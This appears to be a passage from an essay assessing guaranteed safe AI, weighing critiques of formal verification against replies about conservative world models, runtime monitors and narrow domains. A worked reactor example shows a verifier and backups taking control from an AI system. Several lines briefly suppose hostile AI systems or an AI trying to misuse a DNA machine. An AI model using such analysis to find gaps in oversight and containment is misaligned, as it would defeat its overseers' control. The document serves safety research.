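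The first applications are in cybersecurity, where ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects, ranging from containing AI agents to protecting the code on Android phones. The results so far are mainly theory, models and unfinished tools. One team interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry, built mathematical models of its supply chains, and is working with companies to test them. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the theory teams are meant to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for world models, specifications and proofs. Some of those projects have closed and others are still active.

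The programme runs until the end of 2027, and one of its aims is still a demonstration in a field such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA attributes the change of direction to the speed of AI progress and the urgency of cyberattacks, so the change isn't evidence that physical modelling failed. But it does leave the most ambitious part of the proposal largely untested.

### The case against

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that nobody can describe the relevant parts of the world in symbols accurately enough. One of his examples is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers checked the lander's software with a formal tool, but the proof covered the program and not the landing. By one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so perfect software would still leave about 80%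 of the risk.

Biology is much harder to model. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A model also needs data about its starting point, and a map of one-millionth of a human brain took up 1.4 petabytes. Dickson argues that the most worrying threats, such as new diseases and mass deception, all involve human bodies and minds. He adds that a buyer who receives a proof about a machine cannot easily confirm that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes.

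Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used tool for testing software, makes a more general objection in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. A proof that relies on a world model still leaves the problem of showing that the model matches the world, so in his words "you've just moved it around a bit". He would prefer people to spend the time listing specific threats and working out why each one would or would not happen. He likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but thinks many papers claim too much for it.

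Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that writing them down in a model at least lets other people challenge them. That is true, but it does not show that the beliefs are good enough for a guarantee. Their better argument is that a model of the world can be simpler than the system that acts in it. The rules of chess fit on a page, while a strong chess program may contain millions of learned numbers. Moving the difficulty from the system to the world model is worthwhile in such cases, but may not be when the world is more complicated than the system.

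Proponents of guaranteed safe AI also argue that an AI system could be very dangerous only if it could plan reliably, which would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the verifier might approve. The accurate model might also exist only inside the dangerous system.

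### Conservative models

The main reply to Dickson is that an inexact model can still support a proof if it is conservative. Such a model gives a range for each uncertain quantity, and the verifier has to show that the specification holds throughout those ranges. Each range only has to contain the true value, which is a weaker form of realizability.

For example, suppose an AI system controls the cooling of a chemical reactor, and the constraint is that the temperature never passes 100°C. The reaction adds between 2 and 4 degrees a minute, and full cooling removes 5. The controller reads a thermometer once a minute, and each reading is wrong by at most half a degree. If the AI system turns the cooling off, the temperature can rise 4 degrees before the next reading. The verifier therefore lets it choose the cooling only when the reading is at most 95.5, because

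95.5 + 0.5 + 4 = 100

Above a set temperature, a simple backup program applies full cooling, and the temperature falls by at least 1 degree a minute. A reactor that starts below the limit then stays below it, whatever the AI system does.

| Highest heating rate in the model, per minute | Highest reading at which the AI system may choose | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| 4 degrees | 95.5°C | Never above 100°C |
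| 5 degrees | 94.5°C | Never above 100°C |
| 6 degrees | No safe value | 40 minutes from a start at 60°C, with full cooling throughout |
| 10 degrees | No safe value | 8 minutes from the same start |
| No known limit | No safe value | Vacuous |

Going from 4 to 5 degrees leaves the plant with one degree less room to operate. Beyond 5, the cooling may not be able to remove all the heat, and the lasting guarantee no longer holds.

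The same method can deal with human behaviour without predicting it. If an operator might open a valve at any moment and add a degree a minute, the engineers raise the top of the range from 4 to 5. This works because the valve has a limited effect. The method would not work for a person with wide powers, because a model that allows everything they might do would usually include a disaster.

The range itself might also be wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, the guarantee holds with probability at least

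(1 − ε)ⁿ

This formula assumes that the chance of an error is at most ε at each step, even after a run without errors. Without that assumption, the only safe lower bound on the chance of no errors in n steps is 1 − nε. Suppose the engineers know only that ε is between one in 10 million and one in 10,000 per minute. They have to use the larger value, so the bound reaches zero after 10,000 minutes, or about a week. With the smaller value it would take 19 years, so uncertainty about ε can make the guarantee expire a thousand times sooner than necessary.

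Conservative modelling suits the reactor, because engineers can measure the heating and limit the raw material. It works less well for a company that makes DNA to order and wants to screen out dangerous requests. Such a company might accept at most a one-in-a-million chance that an approved order could cause an epidemic. For an unfamiliar sequence, biologists may be able to say only that the chance is between 0 and 1%. That range may well be correct, but its upper end is 10,000 times the limit, so the screen has to reject the order. If the company accepted such orders anyway, the bound on the total risk would reach 100% after a hundred of them. With a cautious model, the reactor gives up a degree or two, but the company could lose much of its business in new research.

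Defenders of the proposal have suggested a simpler biological test. It would compare every protein that a virus's genes encode with every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the sequence only if no pair could let the virus in. They accept that this would also rule out some useful gene therapies. A bigger problem is that the test could miss influenza viruses, because it considers only proteins and these viruses attach to a sugar on the cell surface. A model that leaves out a route to harm is not conservative, and biologists are less likely than reactor engineers to have a complete list of the routes.

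The DNA company could instead adopt a narrower constraint. Omohundro has since explained that he and Tegmark had in mind a biosafety board's list of approved sequences. A proof would show that the machine makes nothing else, even if a capable AI system tries to misuse it. Hatfield-Dodds had read the 2023 proposal as requiring machines to prove DNA safe for humans, and said this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. The list avoids that requirement, but the board then has to judge whether the sequences are safe, because the proof covers only obedience to the list.

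### Detecting a wrong model in time

A second safeguard is to check the model while the system runs. Suppose the reactor's cooling pipe clogs. The proof no longer applies, because it assumed that full cooling always removes 5 degrees a minute, but a monitor can compare the readings with the model's predictions. Under full cooling, the true temperature should fall by at least 1 degree each minute. The errors in two readings can add up to 1 degree, so a reading should never be higher than the one taken a minute earlier. If it is, the monitor triggers another backup, such as a chemical that stops the reaction at once.

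A true rise of 1 degree might still leave the monitor's reading unchanged, and a complete loss of cooling in the next minute could add 4 more before the alarm. The temperature can therefore climb 5 degrees before the second backup acts. To keep it at or below 100, the verifier has to take control from the AI system 5 degrees earlier, at a reading of 90.5.

The monitor in this example is part of the guarantee, although sceptics have remarked that nobody would plan for such a monitor if they really had a guarantee. It lets the proof replace the assumption that the cooling works with three others: that heating stays within 4 degrees a minute, that the thermometer is accurate, and that the second backup works. These are weaker premises if the two backups fail for different reasons, but not if one power cut disables both.

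This defence works only if detection and response finish before the harm occurs. The system also needs a safe state to switch to. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that switching off the controller of a moving car is unsafe, so the car needs a backup that can bring it to a stop. They also suggest approving an AI system for a short period at a time, after which it shuts down or goes into a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. A short period is easier to model, but every period has to end in a state from which the backup can recover.

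The DNA company can easily switch to a safe mode by stopping shipments, but detecting that the model was wrong is harder. If the constraint is to cause no epidemic, the first sign of an error may be a patient who falls ill weeks after delivery, and the company cannot undo the infection. Runtime checking therefore does little for this constraint, which depends on unknown biology. It helps with the constraint to make only listed sequences, which was already easier to prove, because the machine can read back the DNA it has made and destroy any that does not match.

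### Starting with narrow domains

The third reply is that researchers can start in areas where good models exist. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials, DNA machines that cannot make certain pathogens, and AI chips that stop working outside a permitted area. The reactor is another example. Supporters accept that the method suits chatbots poorly, because ordinary conversation has no clear boundary within which to define harm.

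This seems the most sensible of the three replies, but it concedes a good deal to Dickson. It leaves out manipulation and most other harms that depend on how people respond. Supporters answer that many narrow guarantees could add up to wide protection, especially for power grids, water supplies and communications. A verified reactor controller would resist both hostile and incompetent AI systems.

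Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the world will stay with narrow systems. Anyone can turn a capable tool into an agent with a short loop that asks it for the best next action, carries that out, and asks again. He also expects machine learning to outperform handwritten software at many tasks, which would give companies a reason to use the unverified system. ARIA's experience partly supports him, since it gave up its second round of physical projects after powerful models became openly available.

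How much this matters depends on what the guarantee protects. The reactor stays within its limits even if every other company uses unverified AI. The DNA machine prevents a dangerous order from being filled only if the customer cannot place it elsewhere, so other suppliers have to screen orders too. A mathematical proof cannot ensure that they do. An international agreement might, but ARIA has become less hopeful about one.

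### What AI-written proofs change

The objection that proofs take too much work is now much weaker for software. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) puts the work on seL4 at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or roughly 340 lines per person-year. On a 2025 benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. According to *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026), Claude had written 180 million lines of proofs by October 2026 in its work on 123 software libraries.

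Dickson expected AI to help with proving, but he argued that major help with the harder steps, modelling and specification, would arrive only with superintelligence and therefore too late. That now looks too pessimistic for software and well-understood machinery, where AI systems can draft a model and search for cases it leaves out. It still looks reasonable for much of biology. Hatfield-Dodds says that the role of about 40% of the RNA in humans is unknown. Finding out what it does requires experiments, not better proofs. AI may speed up those experiments, but somebody still has to carry them out.

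Two other objections have changed less. Hatfield-Dodds considers the weights of even a small language model far too numerous to reason about, and the results of verification competitions support his view for models of that size. The proposal avoids the problem by checking each action, so the objection matters only where the world model contains a large network. Dickson asks whether a proof describes the machine in front of the buyer. Hardware attestation can partly resolve this question, but Ammann still lists it among the programme's open problems.

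The central disagreement has narrowed. Ammann wants tools that help people audit specifications and assumptions, and she writes in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* that getting these right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". That is close to what Hatfield-Dodds said about moving the problem. The difficulty for the reactor is now mainly the highest possible heating rate, which engineers can measure, but nobody yet knows which numbers to measure for the epidemic screen.
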